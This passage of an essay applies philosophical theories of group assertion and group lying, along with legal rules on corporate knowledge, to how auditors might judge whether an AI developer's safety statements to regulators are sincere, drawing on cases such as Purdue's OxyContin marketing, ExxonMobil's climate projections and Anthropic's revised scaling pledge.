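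A company with thousands of staff can hardly ever speak that way, so it relies on what Lackey calls authority-based assertion. The company asserts a claim if and only if the claim belongs to some subject area and a spokesperson:

1. reasonably intends to convey it through the content of an act of communication,
2. has the authority to convey information in that area, and
3. does so in virtue of that authority, as the company's representative.

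The third condition excludes private conversation. If a tobacco company's spokesman tells his wife on holiday that the company ignored sound evidence about smoking, he is speaking as a husband, even if he could have announced the same thing officially.

By "authority" Lackey means authority that someone actually has, whether or not they ought to have it. It can come from a vote, a contract, a tradition or a lack of objections. If one protester keeps telling reporters what the group thinks and nobody objects, that protester eventually becomes its spokesperson. Spokespeople can also improvise. Suppose a tobacco company instructs its spokesperson to maintain that smoking is safe, and a reporter asks about a disease that nobody at the company has heard of. If the spokesperson says that smoking doesn't cause it, the company has asserted this, although none of its members has any opinion about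 it.

Lackey does require that somebody intend to convey the claim. If a committee's members feed data into a system that publishes a conclusion none of them knows about, Lackey thinks that, strictly, nobody has asserted it. This seems too lenient on an AI developer whose website automatically publishes its models' safety scores. The company chose to publish whatever the system produced, and readers rely on the page as they would on a press release.

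### Proxies and commitments

Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* treats spokespeople as a case of proxy agency, in which one person's act counts as somebody else's. If a homeowner gives a friend power of attorney and the friend signs the sale papers, the homeowner has sold the house. For Ludwig, the group must authorise the spokesperson, and the audience must understand the arrangement and know who has the job. What the spokesperson says in that role then commits the group to acting as if it were true. *What are Group Speech Acts?* (Ludwig 2020) extends this to press releases and web postings, where the audience usually doesn't see the authorised people.

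Lackey objects that a spokesperson doesn't need anyone's acceptance. In her example, a police chief with sole power over the appointment makes a woman the department's spokesperson, and both the sexist public and her fellow officers refuse to recognise her. Lackey thinks the woman still speaks for the department. Ludwig replies that the community whose acceptance matters is the much larger one that upholds the legal system under which the chief appointed her. With that reply, the two accounts agree about most companies. On either account, a developer can still have made a statement through its representative even if a regulator distrusts that representative.

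Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, finds two faults in Lackey's conditions. First, subject area is only one of many possible limits on authority. A company may let a lawyer speak for it only at weekends, or only when the lawyer does not contradict its earlier statements. Second, and more seriously, people can intend to convey a claim without asserting it. Marsili imagines an e-cigarette maker that knows its batteries can explode and advertises, truthfully, that its smoke is safe. It wants customers to conclude that the product is safe, so under Lackey's conditions it has asserted that the product is safe. The same problem arises with advice. A developer that recommends keeping a safety filter switched on has not asserted that the filter works, though it may well want customers to think so.

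Marsili's alternative extends the commitment definition of assertion from individuals to groups. A company asserts a claim only if its spokesperson explicitly presents the claim as true and has the authority to commit the company to it. The company must then give reasons if challenged, and may face criticism or other social penalties if the claim proves false. This account fits official statements better because it separates the sentences a company must defend from the impressions it hoped to create. Either can harm a regulator, so an auditor should record both.

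Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects the division into coordinated and spokesperson cases, partly because it fails to exclude groups that act as proxies for individuals. For instance, a press team that jointly writes a chief executive's personal apology coordinates to convey the apology's claims, but the claims are not the team's own. Garibay Garcia instead proposes a single test of whether the speakers, alone or together, exercise authority to assert on the group's behalf.

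### Four hard cases

*The spokesperson does not believe the statement.* All these accounts still attribute it to the company. Lackey says that a department chair negotiating with university administrators should report the department's view, and would deserve criticism for substituting her own. Ludwig adds that if President Nixon's spokesman privately thought a statement false, Nixon was still responsible for it. A spokesperson who knowingly passes on a dangerous falsehood may share the blame for the harm, but their disbelief shows little about what the company believes unless they are also an operative member. A head of safety's disbelief in the risk assessment she presents is therefore stronger evidence of what the company believes than the disbelief of a press officer who reads it out.

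*The spokesperson exceeds their authority.* Lackey distinguishes a rogue spokesperson from a bad one. Suppose two tobacco spokespeople at the same press conference say that smoking causes emphysema, one because she wants to expose the company and the other because he wasn't listening at the board meeting. Lackey holds that the rogue speaks only for herself, whereas the bad spokesperson has made the company's own assertion, which it must retract. But the audience hears the same words from both, and a company embarrassed by an accurate remark has an incentive to call the speaker rogue. Ludwig lets a company disavow whatever clearly goes beyond its instructions, but suggests that silence may often count as endorsement if the company knows about the remark and has had a chance to disavow it. Outsiders can check whether the company stayed silent.

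*The leader contradicts the institution's experts.* Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, discusses the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who said on taking the job in 2019 that climate change was not the top environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists had written otherwise in their reports for years. Hormio and Lackey would agree that the statement was the EPA's, because its head had the authority to discuss its priorities. Hormio also calls it a lie by the agency, regardless of what its head believed. She holds that an expert organisation's statement is not honest if it conflicts with the organisation's earlier statements, its knowledge or the beliefs of its relevant subgroups, unless the organisation gives a coherent reason for the change.

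Hormio's own reasoning about an imaginary oil company makes this verdict less certain. She treats the company's scientists as the operative members on whether climate science is reliable, and its executives as the operative members on how to respond. Ranking climate change against other environmental problems is partly a judgement about priorities, and the EPA's head had a say in those that its scientists lacked. A flat denial of the scientists' findings would have been a much clearer case. Likewise, an AI developer's chief executive may overrule the safety team on whether a risk is worth taking, but needs a reason to contradict its measurements.

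A statement drafted by lawyers may count as the organisation's own even if no author fully endorses it. The sociologist Erving Goffman, whom Marsili cites, distinguished the person who utters the words, the person who chooses them and the party responsible for them. In a company, these may be a press officer, a legal team and the company itself, and the press officer and lawyers need not agree with the text. Ludwig thinks a group can sincerely announce a conclusion that none of its members believes, provided that the group reached it by a premise-based procedure and the members are jointly committed to acting on it.

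How much of the lawyers' text counts as the company's own depends on who approved it. Ludwig argues that when an organisation leaves the phrasing to someone else, it is committed to the gist of what they say but can disavow details it did not specifically intend. Suppose a board approves the message that a model's risk is low, and lawyers turn this into "we found no evidence of dangerous capabilities". The board could disown the stronger claim unless it also approved the finished letter.

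### Ranking an AI developer's statements

The table lists the kinds of statements a developer makes, from the most clearly official to the least. A system card is a document a developer publishes to describe how it tested a model and what it found.

| Kind of speech | Lackey | Ludwig | Marsili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a legislator, signed for the company | Yes | Yes, including the wording if the company approved it | Yes, except for requests |
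| System card | Yes, including what the company meant to imply | Yes | Yes, but only explicit claims |
| Risk report with named authors | Yes, if they wrote as the company's representatives | Yes, if the company issued it as its position | Yes, if they had authority to commit the company |
| Testimony by an executive | Yes, including improvised answers on authorised subjects | Yes, but only the gist of improvised answers | Yes, for explicit answers within the executive's authority |
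| Executive's essay | Only if written as the company's representative | Only if written on the company's behalf | Only if it commits the company |
| Employee's post marked as personal | No | No | No |

Named authors make it harder to tell whether a risk report's claims are the company's own. Anthropic published the 2025 pilot report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues as its own assessment, so the names are most naturally read as showing who did the work. But if a company merely allows its researchers to publish a paper, the findings are the researchers' own, and "we" refers to them. A company can remove the doubt by stating in the report that it adopts the conclusions.

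Testimony does not fit Lackey's theory perfectly. She argues that spokespeople who speak for a group assert nothing themselves, but a witness under oath is personally responsible for what they say. An executive who testifies that "we consider the risk low" therefore seems to make two assertions, one for the company and one of their own.

Executives' essays are the easiest to reinterpret afterwards. Ludwig describes an interview in which Donald Trump's spokesperson, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, was asked whether Trump accepted Barack Obama's denial that he had ordered surveillance of Trump. She said she wasn't "buying" the denial, but that she could not speak for the president. An executive could similarly publish a reassuring forecast on the company's website and later call it personal opinion.

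An employee's post with a disclaimer usually doesn't count as the company's own statement, including the posts that some AI developers' staff wrote in September 2026. Even if such a post accurately describes what the company thinks, it is one person's report of that view. But it follows from Lackey's protester example that if a company routinely lets an employee announce its positions on a "personal" account, the employee may gain the authority to speak for it despite the label.

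### The leaked message of March 2026

On Friday 27 February 2026, the Trump administration announced that it would remove Anthropic from federal systems, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Within hours, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a message to staff, apparently to every employee on Slack (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of telling "straight up lies". OpenAI maintained that its contract treated domestic surveillance as unlawful.

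The message reached the press on 4 March. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for its tone and said that the message was out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

Part of the message reads like the company's own position. The Decoder quotes Amodei using "our" for the "general sense" that safeguards of OpenAI's kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. Amodei was addressing the whole staff as chief executive about a company dispute, unlike a spokesman chatting with his wife, so on Lackey's conditions this was arguably an assertion by Anthropic to its employees. Marsili would ask whether Amodei was committing the company to the estimate or venting. The accusations against Altman look more like Amodei's own opinion. In the public statement, Amodei also switches voices, apologising as "I"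 and rejecting the government's legal position as "we".

Whether the message shows what Anthropic believed is a separate question. On the Group Agent Account, Amodei is only one of the operative members, so his opinion alone does not settle what the company believed. On the joint commitment account, his colleagues would have had to express agreement. On the functional account, the message counts for more where the company acted on it. Anthropic had refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use", but its published objections already explained that refusal.

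Private words can be as misleading as public ones. Anger can bring out what someone really thinks, but it can also produce claims they would drop an hour later, and a belief is normally more stable than that. Amodei's apology does not settle whether he believed what he wrote, because he apologised for the message's tone and lack of care without identifying any claim as false. A message to every employee also has an audience to win over. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had refused the deal because "we actually cared about preventing abuses". Staff would be glad to read that whether or not it was the whole reason. A private admission that Anthropic's own model was more dangerous than its official reports implied would be much stronger evidence of what he believed, because he would have had little to gain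 from making it up.

### Before asking whether the company was sincere

An auditor should first establish who had authority to speak for the company and on what subjects, using records the company made before anyone disputed the statement. A communications policy that lets the policy team discuss legislation may not let them describe test results. If the company claims a speaker went beyond their instructions, the auditor should ask to see those instructions and find out when the company learned of the statement and whether it issued a correction.

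The auditor also needs to know who approved the exact words. Suppose the ten-person company's spokesperson had followed "the risk is low" with "and our safety reviewers agree", although seven of the ten did not agree and the board had never discussed saying so. If the spokesperson had authority to describe the safety review and misread the ten signatures, Lackey would attribute the extra claim to the company. Ludwig would probably let the board disavow it, but not if the directors had approved the final letter, and perhaps not if they had read it later without correcting it. The auditor should investigate what the spokesperson had been told about the reviewers or, if the directors approved the letter, what they knew about the seven.

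## When an organisation lies, misleads or deceives itself

An auditor may establish that a company made a false statement in its own name and still not know whether it lied. Lackey's definition of a group lie, which Hormio quotes, has three conditions. Applied to a developer and its regulator, the company lies if and only if:

1. it states a claim to the regulator,
2. it believes that the claim is false, and
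3. in stating the claim, it intends to be deceptive towards the regulator about whether the claim is true.

As Dunn notes, Lackey's theory allows a group to lie when none of its members does. For example, a spokesperson may believe the statement they make for the group, while the directors who know it is false say nothing in public.

### Stating a falsehood or only hinting at it

In Marsili's e-cigarette example, the board knows that the battery can explode and tells its marketing staff to make claims only about the smoke, so that it can later deny having called the device safe. The resulting advertisement is a lie under Lackey's theory, but Marsili thinks the company only misled its customers.

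Lackey's defenders could reply that a board that misleads through careful wording shouldn't face a milder charge than one that lies, since it has the same aim and exposes its customers to the same risk. That is a good reason to punish both alike, but lying and misleading leave the listener in different positions. A regulator who notices that a letter mentions only the smoke can ask about the battery, and the company must then admit the defect, refuse to answer or lie. If the company has already given a false answer about the battery, the regulator has no such omission to notice.

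### How sure the company must be

Ball thinks that lying is intentionally asserting something false, and that Lackey's belief condition is therefore too weak. Suppose a company wrongly thinks its model is dangerous and tells the regulator that the model is safe. On Ball's view, the company has tried to lie and failed, because its statement is true. It has still been dishonest, and an auditor should care about that, because a company that reports the opposite of what it believes will sometimes report something false.

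Marsili thinks the condition is too strict. In a fictionalised version of the run-up to the Iraq war, the members of the US National Security Council agree that Iraq probably has no weapons of mass destruction, though they cannot rule out that it does. They hide the contrary evidence, seal the minutes and announce that Iraq has such weapons. They don't outright believe that the announcement is false, so on Lackey's definition they haven't lied. Marsili therefore proposes that a group is insincere if it is more confident that its claim is false than that it is true.

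A looser rule, that a group lies whenever it asserts something it doesn't believe, would also cover the Council, but it would count bullshit as lying. The BP executives in Lackey's example never looked into whether the dispersants were safe, so they were no more confident one way than the other.

Marsili leaves open how to combine the confidence of people who disagree, and the method matters. Suppose three of the ten signatories are 90% confident that the risk is low and the other seven are 20% confident. The average is 41%, so the letter to the regulator is insincere. If the seven are instead 40% confident, the average rises to 55% and the letter becomes sincere, although those seven still think the risk is probably not low.

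The proposal also seems lenient for safety claims. A company that is 55% confident that its model is safe can say "our model is safe" and pass Marsili's test, but a regulator who reads that sentence will assume that the company is much more confident. Marsili could answer that the company has misled the regulator about its confidence without lying about the model. That seems right, and a regulator can guard against being misled in this way by asking for a probability.

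### Whether a lie needs a deceptive aim

Lackey weakened the usual requirement that a liar must want the listener to believe the false claim. For her, it is enough to want to conceal information about whether the claim is true. Marsili argues that even this is too strong. In an imaginary sequel to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, everyone has seen proof that the board commissioned the device that cheated the tests, but a legal technicality means no court can convict anyone as long as the company denies that the board knew. The company issues the denial, expecting nobody to believe it and with nothing left to conceal. Marsili thinks the company is still lying, and so removes the deceptive aim from the definition.

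A defender of Lackey could reply that the denial resembles a guilty defendant's plea of "not guilty", a step in a legal procedure that few people would call a lie. The comparison is weaker if the company repeats the denial in press interviews, where no procedure requires it. The dispute rarely affects official statements about safety, because a company that sends a regulator a claim it believes is false nearly always wants the regulator to act on it.

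### When different people hold the belief and the intention

*On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska, 2023) describes a case in which a reporter asks a drug company's spokeswoman whether an opioid pill is safe once crushed. She doesn't know and has no time to check, so she gives her best guess, that it is. Most of the directors know from confidential tests that crushing the pill destroys its slow-release coating and makes an overdose more likely. They learn of her answer only afterwards.

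On Lackey's account, the company has asserted something it believes to be false. Whether it lied depends on whether it intended to be deceptive, and Lackey mostly leaves readers to choose their own theory of group intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that a group intends something only if each member intends it. Gilbert holds that the members must have committed to it together. Neither condition is met here, so the company has not lied. That seems fair, because the statement was an unlucky guess.

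Hyska then adds an executive who deliberately kept the spokeswoman uninformed, so that nobody could say the company had intended to deceive. The directors still have no intention about her answer, so on Bratman's and Gilbert's theories the company still hasn't lied. Lackey rejected the joint acceptance account because it let a board escape the charge of lying by choosing what the company believes. Her own theory seems to let an executive do the same by arranging who knows what.

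The functional account could avoid this, because it allows a company to have an aim that few of its members know about. But Hyska doubts that Lackey can adopt it. Lackey justifies treating group assertion and group belief differently by the rule that what a group does can differ from what its members do only where one agent can authorise another to do that thing on its behalf. People can authorise somebody to speak for them but not to believe for them. Hyska argues that nobody can intend on another's behalf either. If that is right, Lackey must either abandon the rule or accept that the scheming executive's company did not lie.

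Lackey's best reply is that people can delegate decisions even if they cannot delegate intentions. An investor who lets a broker choose shares has deliberately bought whatever the broker buys. Similarly, a company that puts an executive in charge of briefing its spokespeople has adopted the plans that the executive makes in that role. This ties the deceptive aim to a real person's intention. It also explains why the executive's scheme is the company's, while that of a clerk who hides test results out of spite is not. Lackey would have to accept that one person's intention can be the company's although one person's belief usually cannot. That is plausible, since companies often assign decisions to individuals.

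The people who hold the belief and the person who intends the deception can be different, but they must be linked. The executive must know, or at least suspect, that the directors think the pill is unsafe. An executive who kept the spokeswoman uninformed merely to save money on briefings was careless but did not deceive anyone.

Companies have reasons to blur the links between their own wrongdoing and their employees'. Hyska recalls that Volkswagen blamed its emissions cheating on "a couple of software engineers". National Semiconductor, which had failed to test chips it sold to the US Defense Department, accepted all the blame as a company and denied that any employee deserved blame.

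### A board that sincerely rejects its own experts

Hormio asks whether a company can lie when its directors believe what it says. In one version of her example, an oil company's directors accept their scientists' report on climate change but advertise the opposite to protect profits, which is plainly a lie. In the other, the directors sincerely believe climate science is a socialist ploy against free markets and place the same advertisement. Hormio thinks the company is lying in this version too.

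Her argument rests on what she calls the narrative constraint, which an expert organisation's statement must satisfy to be honest. One part, narrative coherence, is the rule she applied to the EPA, that an organisation needs a coherent reason to contradict what it knows or has said before. The other part, narrative intention, requires the organisation to form its position in good faith from the best evidence it could feasibly obtain. An organisation meets this requirement if it recommends a treatment after reasonable research, unaware that somebody has just developed a better one. The ideological directors do not meet it, and still would not if they hired a consultancy to tell them what they wanted to hear. Hormio thinks their position is closer to a wish than a belief, since people adjust their beliefs to fit the world.

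But dogmatic people do have beliefs, even conspiracy theorists who have ignored all contrary evidence. Narrative intention separates careful beliefs from careless ones, not sincere statements from insincere ones. Hormio herself presents the constraint as necessary conditions for honesty and says it does not define lying. She also suggests that a false message repeated often enough is a lie and no longer an honest mistake, but sincere people repeat their mistakes too.

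Hormio's better argument is that the scientists, as the operative members on this question, reported to the board through the proper channel, so the company knows that the science is reliable even if its directors don't believe it. This makes a good case that the company believes its advertisement is false, but not that it aims to deceive. Hormio locates that aim in the conflict between what the company says and what it knows, but such a conflict is not itself an aim. Calling both versions of the company liars also hides that only one board set out to fool people. The coherence rule does have a practical advantage for an auditor, because it is easier to check whether a company gave a reason for contradicting its experts than to find out what its directors sincerely thought.

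### False statements without an individual liar

Warnings can weaken as they pass up a hierarchy. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 60% chance that a model's safeguards will fail in use. Her manager considers her a worrier and passes on a figure a third lower. Three more managers in turn do the same. The directors hear that the chance is about 12%. Every manager reported an honest opinion, and the directors sincerely tell the regulator that failure is unlikely. Zsámboki (2024), in *Organisational Self-Deception*, gives a similar example, in which a communications department publicises only good results and the organisation later uses that publicity as material for its annual performance report.

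Sometimes there is no warning because nobody has all the facts. Suppose a developer's safety team knows that it tested a model without internet access, and its product team knows that customers will have internet access. The company then writes that it tested the model as customers will use it. Hormio holds that a group can know something that only a few members know, as when three members of a fifty-person choir know the provisional dates of its autumn concerts. But the knowledge must belong to the right roles and lines of communication. If it was nobody's job to compare the two teams' facts, then on her account the developer did not know that its statement was false. Courts, however, have sometimes combined such separate pieces of knowledge.

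Leaders can also deliberately avoid learning bad news. A director might ask staff to report safety findings only by word of mouth, or to hold the results until the letter has been sent. Busy directors also miss reports by accident, so special arrangements for bad news are better evidence of avoidance than a missed report. A director who expected reassuring results would have little reason to delay them.

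An organisation that deceives itself is harder to describe. Zsámboki adopts the philosopher Eric Funkhouser's minimal conception of self-deception, which requires a motive and irrational handling of evidence. Self-deception looks paradoxical in individuals, because they have to both know the truth and not know it, and a plan to fool themselves should fail because they know the plan. An organisation avoids much of this difficulty because some of its members can fool others. Mestre (2025), in *Informational self-deception*, cites the political theorist Hannah Arendt's argument that modern systems of lying led officials to deceive themselves as well as citizens.

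Hyska points out that on Lackey's account a group can also be wrong about its own beliefs. If every director privately thinks the pill is unsafe but assumes the others think it is safe, the company believes the pill is unsafe but also believes that it believes the pill is safe. A staff newsletter saying "we all have confidence in our product" could then deceive the company about what it believes.

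The right charge depends on what the people who approved the statement thought.

| How the false statement arose | Negligence | Bullshit | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers softened a warning | The directors trusted the summary and had no access to the original results | The directors approved the summary without caring whether it was right | The directors saw through the summary and used it anyway |
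| Teams held separate facts | Nobody had the job of comparing them | The drafter made the claim without asking either team | Someone with both facts approved the claim to reassure the regulator |
| Leaders avoided the results | They believed the statement but should have checked | They did not care what the results showed | They thought the statement probably false and wanted to be able to deny knowing |
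| The company fooled itself | The people responsible came to believe the claim after mishandling the evidence | They repeated a slogan that none of them had considered | They still thought the claim false and were fooling only their colleagues |

A false statement can be none of these if the company took reasonable care and was unlucky. A manager who lies to the directors deceives the company, and if the company then repeats the falsehood to the regulator in good faith, the company has not lied.

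### Purdue's claims about OxyContin

In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, one of the related firms behind the opioid painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug with intent to defraud or mislead. It admitted in the *Agreed Statement of Facts*, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia, that from December 1995 to June 2001 "certain" supervisors and employees had marketed OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other pain medicines. The company had no clinical studies showing this, and a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had written in 1995, "I would not allow a 'better' claim."

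Some of Purdue's marketing contradicted its own findings. Purdue trained its sales representatives to say that it was harder to extract the drug from an OxyContin tablet for injection, but its own study had shown that an abuser could recover about 68% of the drug by crushing a tablet, stirring it into water and drawing the liquid through cotton. In 1996, Purdue told the FDA that it had deleted from its launch materials a claim that OxyContin gave "fewer peaks and valleys" in blood levels than immediate-release oxycodone. In 1998, a pharmacist working for Purdue taught the same claim to all its district sales managers, using a graph that did not show the company's clinical data. From 1999, Purdue let some new representatives draw their own graphs during training.

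Purdue also misled people in ways that were not plainly false. Its staff helped to write a journal article on a study of arthritis patients, published in 2000, which reported that "withdrawal syndrome" had not been recorded as an adverse event when patients took scheduled breaks from the drug. A British affiliate had already sent Purdue a list of eight patients in the study whose symptoms might have come from withdrawal, though it cautioned that some might only have been feeling their pain return. In February 2001 a further review listed eleven. The next month an employee asked whether the data were worth writing up or would "add to the current negative press", and a supervisor decided against writing them up. Between the February review and the end of June, Purdue gave its representatives another 10,615 copies of the article.

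Purdue also profited by staying silent. In 1997 some of its supervisors and employees knew that many doctors wrongly thought oxycodone was weaker than morphine, and they decided not to do anything that might correct this mistake.

The plea settles that the company, through some of its staff, intended to mislead, but not what the people at the top believed. Three executives, including the president and the chief legal officer, pleaded guilty to a lesser offence that requires no knowledge of the wrongdoing, and prosecutors did not charge them with knowing about it. In *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc* (2007), Judge Jones accepted the pleas and called the question of prison "a close one", but decided against it because the government had not proved that the three knew about the wrongdoing.

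Whether Purdue lied in Lackey's sense therefore depends on who its operative members were. If they were its most senior executives, the plea does not settle the question. But the supervisors who designed the training had a say in what the company told doctors, so it is more natural to count them. Some representatives may then have resembled Hyska's spokeswoman, sincerely repeating what their trainers had taught them, although in Purdue's case somebody did intend the result. Schwengerer gives another example, Purdue's claim that fewer than 1% of patients became addicted, which he says the company knew was false. The passage of the charge that Jones quotes does not include that figure, so the admission should not be taken to cover it.

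In a 2020 plea agreement, Purdue Pharma admitted that it had falsely told the US Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective programme to keep its drugs off the black market. According to AP's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026), the judge who sentenced the company in April 2026 described "a purposeful, intentional and sophisticated crime scheme", but prosecutors had charged no employee or owner. Steve Miller, who had become chairman to guide the company through bankruptcy, apologised on its behalf "for everything they did".

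### ExxonMobil's forecasts and its public doubts

No comparable admission exists for ExxonMobil, so the evidence about its climate statements has to come from its records. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (*Science*, 2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes searched the company's internal documents and its scientists' peer-reviewed papers for every projection of global warming made between 1977 and 2003. They then compared each projection with the temperatures that followed.

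Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, they forecast warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched the forecasts of independent academic and government scientists. The study also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming no change. The company's average was between 67% and 75%, similar to that of independent models. Its scientists had also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, within five years either way. Yet in 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said publicly that climate projections rested on unproven models or sheer speculation.

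The accuracy of the forecasts is not itself evidence of a lie, because executives can honestly doubt a forecast that turns out right, and a model can be unproven when it is first used. It does count against the company that its scientists' results agreed with those of outsiders and came with stated margins of error, which is hard to reconcile with "sheer speculation". To show that the company lied on Lackey's definition, a critic would also need evidence that the people responsible for its public statements had read those results and believed them. Hormio would require only that the scientists had reported to the executives and that the company gave no good reason for contradicting them.

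The company's scientists also published many of their findings in journals, so it did not conceal the science from other scientists. But most people who read its advertisements or heard Raymond speak would never see those papers. ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion that it knew the truth and misled the public.

### Broken pledges

A pledge expresses an intention, so its sincerity depends on what the company intended when it made it. Marsili gives the example of a university faculty that promises its students never again to accept money from a disgraced donor. The professors are sure that the donor, which is short of funds, will not offer any, but they have agreed to take the money if it does. The pledge is a lie even though they expect it to come true, because they do not intend to refuse the money if it is offered. A faculty that means the promise but accepts the donor's money five years later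 breaks its promise without having lied.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It removed that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors continued would not help anyone. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from the stronger measures it thinks the whole industry should take.

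Critics such as Calvin have a serious case. A promise to stop matters only when a developer has strong reasons to continue, and competition is a major one. Anthropic had competitors in 2023, so it could foresee the competitive pressure it later gave as its reason. The pledge also helped it present itself to recruits, customers and lawmakers as a developer that would stop if it had to. A critic may suspect that Anthropic, like the professors, expected never to face the choice and did not mean to pause if it did.

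The reversal is weak evidence for that suspicion, because a company that had meant the pledge might also drop it on finding that rivals would not slow down. Records from 2023 would be better evidence, such as estimates of what a pause would cost, contracts that would have made a pause impossible, or messages about what to do if competitors carried on. No court has found that Anthropic never meant to keep the pledge, and the company has not admitted it.

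Anthropic had also disclosed, in the 2024 version of the policy, that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anyone who read that passage knew that the commitment was conditional. Still, a company that advertises a pledge but mentions the exception only in the full policy may mislead people who don't read all of it.

A company can also mislead people before it announces a change of policy. Suppose its leaders decide in the autumn not to honour a pledge but leave it on the website until February. Until then the pledge misrepresents their intention, even if they meant it when they wrote it. An auditor can measure the delay by comparing the date of the decision in the board papers with the date of the new policy. A few weeks for drafting would be unremarkable, but it would be hard to excuse executives who kept citing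 the pledge to officials after deciding to drop it.

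## How courts decide what a company knew

To decide whether a company knowingly made a false statement, judges use attribution rules, which determine whose acts or state of mind count as the company's. These rules differ between countries, between regions of the same country and between statutes, so the same letter to a regulator can be fraud under one rule and an honest mistake under another.

### The directing mind

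For most of the twentieth century, English courts decided what a company knew by looking to the few people who ran it. The idea comes from a 1915 case about a ship that ran aground after poor maintenance made its engines fail. The court had to decide whether the cargo had been lost without the "actual fault or privity" of the company that owned the ship. Viscount Haldane, one of the judges, looked for the person who was the company's "directing mind and will". That phrase kept its authority for eighty years, according to a lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), a London association of barristers.

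The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), decided by the House of Lords. A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf, because the manager had not checked. Tesco had a defence if the mistake was the fault of "another person" and the company had taken all reasonable precautions. The judges held that the manager was another person, and his failure was not the company's, because he only carried out the directors' instructions under a system of supervision they had set up.

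According to Hansard (1971), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the MP Charles Fletcher-Cooke complained weeks after the decision that nobody had expected a large firm to escape liability by blaming one of its managers. The minister replied that the decision had not significantly weakened the law. But the rule favours large companies, because a shopkeeper who makes the same mistake is the directing mind of the shop, while a chain has many layers of staff between its directors and the people who run its shops.

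The directing mind rule resembles the philosophical accounts that count operative members, but it counts very few people. Unlike the joint commitment account, it can treat a managing director's secret knowledge as the company's even if no colleague has agreed to anything. A company also benefits under the rule when its directors hear no bad news. If the seven doubters at the invented company told nobody, the company would be innocent because its directors were sincere.

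### Choosing the person to suit the statute

The Privy Council's decision in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995) changed how courts decide whose knowledge counts as a company's. The chief investment officer of an investment company and a senior colleague used funds that the company managed to buy a large shareholding. New Zealand law required the company to give notice of the holding, but it did not. The board and the managing director did not know about the purchase, so a court that counted only their knowledge would have had to clear the company.

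In *Meridian*, Lord Hoffmann wrote that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only rules about whose acts count as its acts. The ordinary rules come from the company's constitution and the law of agency. When they do not suit a particular statute, judges must work out whose knowledge the statute was meant to cover. The statute in *Meridian* was meant to let the market know quickly who was buying shares, so the investment officer's knowledge counted as the company's. Otherwise a company could avoid the duty to disclose by having a board that paid no attention to its investment managers.

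The same reasoning could make a safety team's knowledge count as the developer's under a law that required developers to report dangerous test results, even if the directors had not seen the results. This approach resembles Pettigrew's proposal to choose an account of group belief according to the remedy. Which members count as operative also depends on the question, as it does in several philosophers' accounts.

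Because the rule is flexible, its results are hard to predict. Lim (2021) counts at least seven decisions on attribution by top common law courts within a decade. Lim says that most judges and commentators have adopted Hoffmann's approach, but thinks it can be criticised for creating uncertainty. A company may not learn whose knowledge counts until a court has interpreted the statute.

### Any employee acting in role

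American federal criminal law uses a much broader rule, known as respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). A company is responsible for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Cent. R. R. v. United States* (1909), in which managers at a railway had given sugar shippers illegal refunds on its published rates. The company objected that a conviction would punish innocent shareholders, but the court upheld the conviction.

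The benefit requirement matters when an employee deceives the company as well as the public. In *Makor Issues & Right v. Tellabs Incorporated*, a securities case, Posner (2008) imagines an employee who embezzles tens of millions of dollars and hides the loss, knowing that the company will therefore overstate its assets to investors. The company has not committed fraud, even if the embezzler's superiors were careless, because the embezzler was not trying to benefit the company.

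This rule is closest to Ludwig's philosophical theory of proxy agency. The rule goes further, though, because it transfers the employee's guilty state of mind to the company as well as the act, and Lackey denies that anyone can believe something on another's behalf. A court applying the rule need not claim that the company as a whole believed anything, because the rule only makes the company responsible for the employee.

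The rule can therefore be harsh. One junior tester who falsifies a result to help meet a launch date can make the company guilty, even if the directors forbade this and tried to prevent it. Much depends on whether prosecutors think the company deserves to be charged. But the rule also misses some serious failures, because it requires at least one guilty employee, and a badly organised company may have none.

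### Adding up what employees know

In *United States v. Bank of New England*, Judge Bownes (1987) approved a way of filling that gap. American banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that by handing a single teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

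The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew through their work. So if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The bank argued that this would let a jury convict it for poor internal communication. Bownes answered that large companies routinely divide up knowledge, and should not be able to plead innocence because no one employee had put the parts together.

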